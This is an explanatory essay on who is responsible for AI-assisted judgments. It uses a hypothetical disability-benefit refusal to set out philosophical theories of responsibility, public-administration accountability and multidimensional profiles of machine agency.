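# Who can be held accountable for an AI-assisted judgment

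## What does it mean to answer for an AI-assisted judgment?

An AI-assisted judgment is a conclusion that a person or institution presents as its own but reached partly with an AI system. Employers use such systems to choose between job applicants, lenders to assess credit risk, and doctors to make diagnoses. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) draws its material from COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk from 1 to 10 and that American courts have used to help decide bail and sentencing. Newer systems also search files, summarise them and write the text that is sent out. When such a judgment is wrong and harms someone, people who ask who is responsible may want to know who was at fault, who has to explain the judgment, who will pay for the harm, or who must put it right, and these need not be the same person.

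Suppose a caseworker at a public benefits agency is deciding a disability benefit claim from a former warehouse worker with epilepsy. The agency's AI system retrieves his medical records, summarises them on one page and scores his eligibility at 31 out of 100. The agency treats any score under 50 as a likely refusal, so the system also drafts a refusal letter. The caseworker reads the summary, finds that it matches the two records she checks, and signs the letter. Four months later an appeal tribunal overturns the refusal. A neurologist had written that the man's seizures now came every week, which was enough to qualify him, but that letter had been archived under an old claim number and the retrieval step missed it. The caseworker could have searched the archive by hand, but nothing in the summary suggested that she should, and she had twenty claims to close that day.

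### Output, judgment and decision

The system's output is the retrieved records, the summary, the score and the draft. The judgment is the caseworker's conclusion that the man does not meet the conditions for the benefit. The decision is the act of refusing him, which takes effect when she signs and changes his income. These usually go together, but not always. Another caseworker might see the same score and conclude that the man qualifies. A caseworker might also conclude that he qualifies but refuse him because a rule forbids her to depart from the score. Or she might sign without forming any view of him, so that the agency decides the claim without anyone in the office having judged it.

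Someone who judges that the man does not qualify takes this to be true, and so takes on the burden of having reasons for it. The philosopher Angela Smith bases her whole account of moral responsibility on this burden in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). On her view, a person is responsible for something if it makes sense, in principle, to demand that they justify it. That covers beliefs and many unintended omissions as well as deliberate acts, because all of these normally reflect how the person weighs reasons. It does not cover a person's height, because someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can only be asking for an explanation, not a justification. The person need not have gone through their reasons consciously, as long as they had some and others can reasonably expect them to defend those reasons.

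Smith's contrast between explaining and justifying applies here. "The system gave him 31" explains how the caseworker came to refuse the claim, but it justifies the refusal only if she had grounds for treating the score as good evidence about this man. The philosopher Graham Hubbs says that to answer for an attitude is to give reasons that at least purport to justify it. Even poor reasons can therefore count as an answer. The judgment's warrant, meaning what would actually entitle her to it, is a separate matter.

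### Attributability, answerability and accountability

The caseworker's signature caused the refusal, but causing something does not by itself make a person morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. The other requirements depend on the kind of responsibility.

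In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility in reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf had criticised theories that trace an act to the agent's "real self", meaning the values by which she governs her will. Wolf argued that if a terrible upbringing gave her those values, tracing the act to them yields only a superficial verdict on her. Watson thought the verdict went deeper. According to Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Watson's idea is that an act is attributable to a person if it expresses what sort of person she is and what she values.

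Two caseworkers might sign the same letter refusing the man with epilepsy. One thinks that most claimants exaggerate, and a low score fits that belief. Her refusal is attributable to her in Watson's sense. The other would have been glad to find the neurologist's letter. Her refusal reveals little about her values, though it may reveal a flaw in how she forms beliefs, which is that she trusts a tidy page too readily. In *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, Luvisotto argues that philosophers have modelled responsibility for beliefs on accountability for actions and have neglected attributability, which she explains in terms of virtues.

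Watson's other kind of responsibility is accountability. People demand certain conduct of one another and respond adversely when they do not get it. Adverse treatment can be unfair, so holding someone accountable requires more than judging their character correctly. Accountability also involves the people to whom conduct is owed, and *Holding others responsible* takes up Watson's remark that a person is responsible to others for something. The caseworker owes careful work to both the claimant and her employer, and the twenty claims a day affect how harshly either may fairly treat her.

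David Shoemaker added answerability as a separate kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and Smith replied in a paper with the same main title. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, links attributability to a person's character, answerability to her judgment and accountability to her regard for others, and someone may be responsible in one sense and not in another. One signature on a busy day is little evidence of the caseworker's character. She is clearly answerable for her judgment, since she can say what she thought counted against the claim. It is harder to tell whether she showed the man enough regard, though she did open two records.

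Smith denies that there are three kinds of responsibility, and she disputes Shoemaker's examples. He describes the mother of a serial killer who cannot stop caring for her son although she thinks him worthless. He argues that her care reflects on her but that it would be pointless to ask her for reasons, so attributability can exist without answerability. Smith objects that obsessive-compulsive disorder also shapes what a person does and feels, yet hardly anyone thinks the sufferer responsible for it. Shoemaker also contrasts two husbands. One disappoints his wife by giving her carnations, which she dislikes, every anniversary. The other has affairs, which drive his wife to swing a golf club at him. Shoemaker finds only answerability in the first marriage and accountability in the second. Smith replies that if the first wife finally lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about her husband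 would have changed. She thinks the affairs are a worse failing, but one for which the husband is answerable in the same way.

Smith's argument about the carnations is the more convincing one. It would mean that the claimant's anger at the caseworker and a quiet request for her reasons are responses of different strength to the same responsibility. But even if Smith is right, the institutional side needs its own term. Examining the caseworker's reasons would not show whether a manager can discipline her, because that depends on her contract and the agency's rules.

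### Blame, control and knowledge

To blame someone is to hold a fault against her, in attitude or in treatment. Much recent philosophy on blame starts from P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson drew attention to the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, with which people respond to the good or ill will that others show them. People resent an injury done out of contempt in a way that they do not resent the same injury done by accident. Resentment can turn out to be unwarranted in two ways, usually known by Watson's terms "excuse" and "exemption". An excuse shows that the person did not disregard others after all. An exemption applies to someone, such as a young child, from whom nobody can reasonably demand regard for others.

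The claimant may at first resent the caseworker as though she had disregarded him. Once he learns where the neurologist's letter was, and that nothing on her screen pointed to it, he has reason to resent her less. She has an excuse, but he can still demand that she take care next time.

A person is to blame for what she did only if she had control over it and understood it. Lima and colleagues trace these two conditions back to Aristotle. People commonly make excuses by claiming that one of them was not met.

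In an influential 1998 account, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that an agent controls an act if it results from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons, so that in a suitable range of cases, sufficient reason to act otherwise would have made a difference. The caseworker's own deliberation passes this test because she would have granted the claim if she had seen the neurologist's letter. If the retrieval step counts as part of the process, the combined process fails the test because it did not respond to the one reason that mattered. The requirement that the process be the agent's own favours counting only her deliberation, so the caseworker had control but lacked information.

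That makes knowledge the main issue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry states the condition, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if she was aware of the likely consequences, or could and should have been. The caseworker could have found the letter. Whether she should have depends on what a competent caseworker checks and on how much checking the agency's targets leave time for. Some philosophers, including Smith, reject a general requirement of control. They think an oversight that nobody chose can still be blameworthy if it reflects what the person thought worth her attention, so they would ask why the caseworker stopped at two records.

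A person can also be answerable for a judgment without being to blame for it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish a justification, which denies that the conduct was a fault, from an excuse, which admits the fault but denies blame for it. The caseworker would justify her conduct by saying that her job required her to check only two records. She would excuse it by saying that she ought to have searched the archive but had never heard of the old claim numbers. Either would count as an answer. Baum and colleagues also argue that a person can owe an answer without being at fault, if her role gave her an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. Their example is the head of a research group who writes the rules for her own AI secretary. The caseworker chose neither the system nor its settings, so this argument seems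 to fit the agency that bought the system better than it fits her.

### Looking back and looking ahead

We blame people for things they have already done. Responsibility can also mean a duty to see to something in the future, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the responsibilities of a role as its example. Lima and colleagues gave participants separate statements about duty and blame in bail cases, such as that someone "should ensure that the rights of the defendant are protected" and that someone deserves blame for violating those rights.

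Baum and colleagues follow the legal philosopher R. A. Duff in holding that what a person must answer for depends on what her role required her to guard against. In the benefits office, the caseworker must answer for the missing letter if her job included checking that the file was complete. If the agency had told staff that the system did this, she has less to answer for and the agency has more. After the appeal, someone also has a new duty to repair the retrieval step and look for other claimants with old numbers. The vendor may be the right party to do this, whether or not anyone blames it.

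A few philosophers have explained blame by its future effects. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where punishment or reward would work as a motive. On that theory, the agency could discipline the caseworker because doing so would make her colleagues more careful. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is directed at the person who did wrong, whereas a concern with good effects extends to anyone the response might influence. In exceptional cases, that concern could support blaming someone known to be innocent.

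### Answering to a forum

Scholars of public administration use "accountability" in a more concrete sense than Watson did. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for instance, usually cannot enforce anything but can still be effective.

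By this test, an agency that published the error rates of its scoring system would be transparent but not yet accountable, since no particular forum would be questioning it. Good character is not enough either. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, the quality of a conscientious official, from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement by which a forum can require her to explain herself. A caseworker may be quite willing to explain her decisions, but she is not accountable in the second sense if nobody has the standing to question her.

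The actor varies with the forum. The agency has to defend its decision before the appeal tribunal. The caseworker answers to her manager, who can ask why she stopped at two records and can put a note in her file. The manager might add that note even if nobody has good reason to blame her, or leave it out even if the claimant has excellent reason to. The vendor answers to the agency under a contract, but perhaps not to any forum that the claimant can reach. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) adopts a version of Bovens's definition that Maranke Wieringa adapted to AI. This version counts developers, users and decision-makers among the actors, and a forum may examine the whole system or one part of it, such as the code.

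### The problem of many hands

A forum that wants to know who produced the refusal faces what Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's actions that outsiders struggle to establish who did what and how much each should answer for. Bovens adds that people join and leave organisations. For example, the committee that set the cutoff at 50 may have dissolved years ago.

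| Who | Contribution to the refusal | What they knew or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Built a retrieval step that searched only under current claim numbers, and a summary that gave no warning of gaps | Could have tested for misfiled records; knew nothing about this claimant |
| Agency | Bought the system, set the line at 50, kept old claim numbers in its archive | Knew its own archive; could have told the vendor about it |
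| Manager | Set the target of twenty claims a day | Knew how long a search by hand takes |
| Caseworker | Read the summary, checked two records, signed | Could have searched the archive; had no sign that she should |

Control and knowledge are split across these rows. The vendor, which controlled the retrieval step, did not know the archive. The agency did, but it had not written the software. Some philosophers conclude that in such cases nobody may be responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Lima and colleagues also mention a "problem of many things". The search index, the summarising model and the scoring rule interact, and the fault may lie in how they fit together.

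Bovens describes four ways a forum can proceed. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, which is quickest for the claimant but doesn't establish which official did what. It can start with the head of the agency and let each superior question the level below, following a chain of command that doesn't include the vendor. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens considers unfair except in small bodies whose members decide together. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens thinks this last approach is the most morally adequate, but it is the one that requires somebody to reconstruct every row of the table.

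The caseworker might say that her contribution made no difference, because any colleague would have signed the same letter. Christopher Kutz considered a much graver version of this argument. The Allies sent far more bombers to Dresden than its destruction required, so each pilot could say that the city would have burned without him. Kutz judged the pilots by the intentions and attitudes with which they took part, not by how much each of them caused. By that standard, it would matter whether, when she signed, the caseworker thought she was deciding a man's claim or clearing an item from a list.

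The caseworker has no less to answer for because other parties are also responsible. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each person's slice leaves less for the others. Two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, and the remaining question is who has to answer first. The claimant can ask the agency why it never told the vendor about the old claim numbers, and he can still ask the caseworker why she stopped after two records.

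## How do multidimensional accounts describe machine agency?

The table of contributors to the refusal has no row for the AI system in the benefits office. Whether it should have one depends partly on whether the system is an agent, meaning something that acts, as people and animals do, and not just something people use.

### Why a yes or no serves badly

Philosophers have defined agency both narrowly and broadly, but neither kind of definition helps much in distinguishing between AI systems. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) takes a narrow definition from Donald Davidson, under which a system acts only if its own beliefs and desires cause its behaviour in the right way. Longin concludes that no AI system qualifies, because whatever its states represent comes from its developers. On a broad definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues,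 an agent is distinct from its surroundings, acts on them and follows norms of its own. A living cell meets these conditions, and Longin argues that every AI system does too. Both definitions therefore classify a robot vacuum cleaner and a program that diagnoses disease the same way.

Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on who applies the conditions. Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Barandiaran and a co-author applied the same three conditions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and concluded that the models are not agents. They read the conditions more strictly than Longin, requiring a system's norms to come from what it needs to continue existing, while Longin accepts a goal that a developer programmed.

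Companies also disagree about what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. Engineers may use the word for a program that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective through many steps, or one that adapts over time, though each needs different tests. Singapore conceded in its January 2026 governance framework for such systems that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, as Raji and Bashir report in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026).

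Longin's solution is a scale with the broad definition at the bottom, the narrow one at the top and other levels in between. For a middle level he suggests a "minimal theory of mind", which psychologists use to explain how young children keep track of what others believe. A system at this level links the movements it observes to goals, records where someone encountered an object, and predicts that the person will act as if the object were still there even after it has moved. In 2020 Longin knew of no system that did all this, but he thought one combining programmed rules with machine learning could.

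A single scale of agency can only rank systems from less to more. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, point out that a robot may need no help on a factory floor but a great deal in a public square, or may steer itself well while people set all its goals. Describing such a robot requires several scales.

### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) describes a system by its levels of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. These five dimensions together make up the system's agency profile.

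A system is minimally goal-directed if there are states that it reaches for in many kinds of situation and returns to when something disturbs it. Dung follows Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if crediting it with that goal helps people to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances. So does a chess program, whose moves are easier to follow for someone who assumes that it is after the queen. A pocket calculator does not, since it keeps returning to no particular state. A highly goal-directed system represents how good each outcome would be and, separately, how likely each action is to bring that outcome about. It then works out the expected value of each action *a* over the possible outcomes *s*,

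EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*),

and takes the action with the highest value. A system that runs on habit stores a value for each action directly and has no separate record of the outcomes. Researchers can tell the two apart in animals by spoiling a reward that the animal has learned to work for. An animal that represents the outcome soon stops working for it, while an animal acting from habit carries on.

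Minimal autonomy is the ability to start behaving without a specific prompt from someone else. Animals and computer-controlled video game characters have it, but televisions do not, nor does ChatGPT as Dung describes it. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, to the point of developing goals the designer never intended. Dung's example is a cat, which acquires new preferences over its life.

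Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else stepping in. A system has none if it only presents information for a human to act on, and Dung puts language models without added tools in this category. A system has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without help or supervision. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on the other dimensions of agency.

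To plan even minimally, a system must have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others. Scrub jays can do this, and so can programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to maximise their total reward over time and will therefore pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. Hard-wired sequences do not count as planning. The further ahead a system can plan coherently, the higher its level.

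Intentionality here means acting for reasons. Patrick Butlin has argued that some reinforcement learning systems already do so, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung replies that this only restates the high level of goal-directedness. For intentionality he requires beliefs, meaning states that carry information, combine flexibly with one another and with the system's motives, and change with new evidence. At the highest level, the system can also reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Humans can do this, and Dung allows that intelligent animals perhaps can to some degree. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in a less sophisticated way.

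Goal-directedness is the only one of the five dimensions that all the others require. Dung imagines a robot that picks its movements at random. It starts moving and knocks things over without help, so in a strict sense it is autonomous and effective, but it has no goals. Because he treats the other dimensions as ways of pursuing goals, he scores a system without goals at zero on all of them and does not count it as an agent. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of each other, so a system might be high on any one of them and low on the rest.

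Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of his account because nobody knows how to establish whether a machine has experiences. If agency required them, every claim about agency would be equally contested. He also wants the concept of agency to explain differences between animals and machines that theories of consciousness do not cover. His account therefore allows for a being with the highest level on all five dimensions but no experiences, though he considers it an open empirical question whether such a being could exist.

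### Comparing two profiles

With five dimensions, it is no longer obvious what it means to call one system more of an agent than another. Let *a*₁ to *a*₅ be the levels of system A and *b*₁ to *b*₅ those of system B. Then A has more agency than B only if

*a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ on every dimension, and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ on at least one.

Dung writes "if" where this version has "only if". But he presents the condition as what makes the comparison true and gives no method for weighing one dimension against another, so it is natural to read his "if" as "if and only if".

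Dung does not use numbers, but for the three invented machines below, 0 means none, 1 means a minimal or low level, and 2 means a high level.

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Warehouse robot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivery planner | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The warehouse robot has more agency than the vacuum cleaner, because it is higher on goal-directedness and planning and equal on the rest. The delivery planner, which works out a month of routes when a dispatcher asks for them, cannot be ranked against the warehouse robot, because it plans further ahead but is lower on autonomy and efficacy. Adding up the levels would put the robot ahead by six to four, but this assumes that a step of efficacy is worth as much as a step of planning, and nothing in the account supports that.

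Mathematicians call an ordering of this kind a partial order. In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury J. (2026) also uses one, instead of an evolutionary ladder, in a theory of agency in living things. Many pairs of systems cannot be ranked this way. If the levels of minimally goal-directed systems were spread at random over the scale in the table, only about 28 per cent of pairs could be ranked. The share is probably higher among real systems, because abilities tend to improve together.

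### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

Dung wants a concept of agency for comparative research on minds, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want one that helps regulators match oversight to a system. They compared seven definitions from computer science and settled on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. None requires anything like a human mental state. They adapted the autonomy levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. In the table, the "principal" is whoever directs the system.

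| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task under direct oversight of the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
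| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal supplies critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does every task in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Sets its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

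Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on how much that environment matters to people. In effect, a system gets 1, 2 or 3 points for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact. It gets no extra points if its environment is simulated, one if humans must carry out its effects (a "mediated" environment), and two if it acts physically. A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment. A robot with a limited range of actions thus reaches level 3, as does a program with complete control over a simulated world.

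Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems this way.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves in the board game Go without help, but people start and end its games, and it affects nothing outside them. ChatGPT-3.5 needs a human to prompt it and check its answers, and it changes the world only by influencing what people think and do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, could also control a browser and call other programs. A Waymo car drives itself through traffic while balancing safety, speed and comfort, and sometimes requests human assistance, but it can only drive.

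Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not say when one profile as a whole exceeds another. Under Dung's rule, Claude 3.5 ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo, but the other three of the six pairs cannot be ranked. Waymo and Claude 3.5 are one of those pairs, but only because of generality, a dimension Dung's scheme does not include. Without it, Waymo would have more agency than Claude 3.5. An overall ranking therefore depends on the choice of dimensions as well as on the machines. Lassiter and Bent use another list, which includes learning and the ability to stay consistent over time.

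The two schemes can define the same term differently. For Dung, a chatbot that waits for a prompt has no autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 for autonomy because, once prompted, it composes its answer alone. They also give it some efficacy because it influences people, while Dung gives it none. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity covers much of what Dung calls planning, but their scheme has no counterpart to Dung's intentionality.

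### Two systems on both schemes

The caseworker's system runs when she opens a claim, follows steps that the vendor fixed in advance, and leaves the signature to her. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 newer, widely used agents that work differently, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its entry requirements are based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. An agent must have at least level 3 autonomy, be able to make three or more tool calls unaided in pursuit of a broadly stated task, have permission to change things on a computer, and be versatile enough to take on new tasks. If the agency gave such an agent access to its files and payment system and told it to settle the day's claims under the caseworker's supervision, the agent could decide for itself to search under old claim numbers.

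| | Caseworker's system | Tool-using agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dung** | | |
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal at least |
| Autonomy | None; she starts it | None, if it waits for instructions |
| Efficacy | None; she acts on its output | Low; it acts and she supervises |
| Planning | None; the steps are fixed | Minimal at least |
| Intentionality | None apparent | Unsettled |
| **Kasirzadeh and Gabriel** | | |
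| Autonomy | 2 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 4 |
| Generality | 2 | 3 |

The tool-using agent has more agency under both schemes. These levels are judgments, and the agent's are cautious estimates based on the levels Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5.

The two efficacy rows matter most for AI-assisted judgments. The caseworker refused the claim after reading the system's summary and score, yet Dung's scheme gives the system no efficacy because a human stood between it and the decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count influence through humans, which fits the office better. Their scheme is harder to apply to the newer agent. When the agent stops a payment, no human carries out the change, nothing is simulated, and no physical object moves. The level of 3 depends on classing the payment system as a mediated environment, because no other category fits better.

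A profile also describes a system as people have set it up, not the language model inside it. The vendor and the maker of the newer agent might use the same model, but their systems could still have different profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that adding tools or memory can change a profile considerably, and suggest regularly reassessing agents for each use.

### Can anyone measure the levels?

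Dung claims six virtues for his account. It allows for agents of any origin and any material, though so does any account open to machines. It also distinguishes agency from intelligence and sentience, and stays close to how people already use the word. The remaining two virtues, informativeness and determinacy, are harder to achieve together.

There is a strong case that a multidimensional profile is more informative than simply calling a system an agent, which would give the benefits agency almost no information. If the agency knew that the system does most tasks alone but cannot issue a refusal, it would know where a human still has to act. Fourie adds that a profile gives the degree of a system's agency but does not settle whether that agency is moral or merely legal, which matters for responsibility.

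Dung uses "determinacy" to mean that for most kinds of being, there is a fact about whether they are agents, and that researchers can find evidence of it. He argues that researchers can study every dimension of agency. They can observe whether a system needs someone to start it. They may be able to tell that it plans from its training or algorithm, as with AlphaGo's search procedure. He suggests studying intentionality by examining how a system explains itself and what it represents internally.

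These methods can determine whether a system has some level of a dimension, but often not which level. Suppose the agency set the caseworker's system to run every night on newly arrived claims. The system might then count as minimally autonomous because nobody would be prompting it, although it would be doing the same work. Similar doubts arise with the levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define. They place ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3 for goal complexity, where a system breaks a complex goal into subgoals, but they also note that it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are sufficiently complex.

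Where researchers have proposed numbers, these capture only part of a dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that metrics still need to be chosen and validated, and for efficacy they suggest "empowerment", which measures how much a system's actions can affect what it later observes. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about the next observation:

empowerment = max I(*A*; *O*), taken over all ways of choosing the action *A*.

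Empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if each of three actions led with certainty to a different observation, and 0 if the system's actions made no difference to what it observed. Wilson and colleagues use the measure to separate agents with no, intermediate and high agency, but their demonstration is a small maze with three actions and four possible observations. Empowerment also doesn't measure what is at stake, so choosing between two fonts and choosing between granting and refusing a benefit could each carry one bit.

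Goal-directedness is difficult to separate from skill, because a model may fail a task either by not pursuing the goal or by being unable to do the work. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on subtasks to infer their capabilities, then measures how far they use those capabilities in the full task. The result is only as reliable as the inference from the subtasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with an analysis of the model's internal representations. Most testing is narrower. Lassiter and Bent say that the nine benchmarks in a prominent agent leaderboard measure specific capabilities, such as solving programming problems, rather than the components of agency.

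A deeper objection is that there may be no single fact to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary choices, such as where the system ends and its environment begins. In the benefits office, the system could be the language model alone, which only returns text, or all the software, or the software and the caseworker together, which can refuse a claim. Its efficacy ranges from none to a good deal depending on that choice, though nothing in the office changes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies that agency would then be relative to a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. That is a reason to dislike the conclusion, but it does not show that the boundary isn't a matter of choice.

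The choice of boundary does less harm in practical comparisons, provided that people state the boundary and use the same one for both systems. Dung's rule also doesn't require exact numbers. People only have to judge, on each dimension, whether one system is higher or the two are level. The newer agent ranks above the caseworker's system on efficacy if it has permission to change the payment records, which anyone at the agency can check. There is no comparable check for intentionality, so whether one language model acts for reasons more than another remains largely a matter of interpretation.

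## What do accounts of machine agency leave out about responsibility?

An agency profile records whether a system can change payment records by itself, but not how often caseworkers follow its recommendations. This matters for responsibility because a system that only gives advice can still determine who gets a benefit if caseworkers usually follow it.

### The argument from efficacy

Dung counts a system as having no efficacy if it "merely presents information to the human on which the latter then acts". He takes this dimension of agency from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), who call it "directness of impact" in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*.

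Efficacy, as Dung defines it, can't measure how far an adviser, or an advisory system, shapes other people's judgments. Suppose a minister signs whatever her adviser recommends. The adviser signs nothing himself, so everything he achieves in the job passes through her. By Dung's definition he has no efficacy in that role, even though his advice determines what she signs. An adviser whom she always ignored would also have none.

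A defender of the definition could reply that the minister can always refuse to sign. Her veto is a safeguard, and anyone deciding whether to let a system make payments needs to know whether a human can veto them. But how much her veto protects anyone depends on whether she reads the papers, which depends on her and her working day.

Dung doesn't claim that his profile settles questions of responsibility. He sets aside the literature on whether AI systems can be moral agents, because acting on moral reasons is a special form of agency and a system can be an agent without it. It would be a mistake to treat a low efficacy score as evidence that people were making the decisions.

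### Two offices with the same profile

Suppose a northern and a southern benefits office use the same tool with the same settings. Caseworkers in the northern office read the file and depart from the tool's score in 30% of claims, while those in the southern office depart from it in 0.5%. The tool's profile is the same in both offices because the software, its permissions and the way it starts are the same.

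Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do count influence through humans, but their efficacy levels reflect the kind of change a system can make, not how often people accept its advice. Empowerment, the measure they suggest for efficacy, could separate the offices if an assessor treated the caseworkers as part of the tool's environment. The tool's action is then a score above or below 50, and the next observation is the caseworker's decision. If caseworkers depart from the score with probability *p*, whichever way it points and whatever the file contains, then

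empowerment = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This gives about 0.12 bits in the north office, where *p* is 0.3, and about 0.95 bits in the south office, where *p* is 0.005. A tool whose score determined the outcome of every claim would have 1 bit. The tool therefore has roughly eight times as much influence in the south, but the number depends on both the tool and the office, so a new manager could change it without any change to the software.

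The assumption about *p* is also strong. An office that read every file carefully might still depart from the score only once in 200 claims if the tool was nearly always right. Managers need to know what the caseworkers would have decided if the score had been wrong. They could test this by putting some files with deliberately wrong scores into a trial queue, because careful readers would catch most of them and people who simply sign would catch hardly any.

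If the south caseworkers do simply sign, they can justify refusing a claim only by saying that the tool gave it a low score, whereas a north caseworker can say what in the file counted against it. A south caseworker is still answerable in Smith's sense, but she can explain much less. The claimant can also ask the caseworker's manager why nobody questioned an office that almost never disagreed with its software.

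### Authority, reasons, goals, challenge and repair

The offices could differ in other ways that would not appear in the profile either.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and role | A caseworker can overrule the score herself | She needs her manager's approval |
| Access to reasons | She opens the whole file | She sees the score and a one-page summary |
| Who set the goals | Managers chose the cutoff of 50 after a trial | Managers kept the vendor's default of 50 without reviewing it |
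| Who may contest | The claimant can ask her to reconsider, then appeal | He can only appeal |
| Who must repair | One official reports errors to the vendor and reopens similar claims | Nobody has this task |

*Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026), a study of how researchers write about generative AI in universities, offers three useful terms for these differences. Functional agency is performance that has consequences. Epistemic authority is a warranted capacity to judge a claim and endorse it. Normative accountability is an obligation to justify a decision and bear the consequences. The tool has functional agency in both offices, which is what a profile describes. The north caseworker has epistemic authority over the claim because she has read the file. The south caseworker has the official power to sign but little epistemic authority. Both women are still accountable for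 their refusals.

Poudyal also distinguishes all of these from being the grammatical subject of a sentence. The sentence "The system refused the claim" does not establish that the system had the authority to refuse anything or that it owes anyone an explanation.

Poudyal holds that a full statement of responsibility specifies who is responsible, for which claim or decision, what they are expected to do, to what standard, to whom they owe a justification, and what happens if they fail. "Outputs must be verified" specifies little more than the expected action. A fuller rule for the benefits office might require the caseworker to search under both old and current claim numbers before she refuses a claim, to show the appeal tribunal a record of the search, and to reopen the claim if she skipped the search.

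Poudyal used a program to count how often, in 366 titles and abstracts, a word for an actor came shortly before a verb or phrase of a given type, such as action or responsibility. AI had 447 of these links, of which 352 were to words for action and none were to words for responsibility. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the other actors together had only four links to responsibility. If those four had been distributed at random among all the actors, in proportion to each actor's total links, AI would have had none about 9 per cent of the time.

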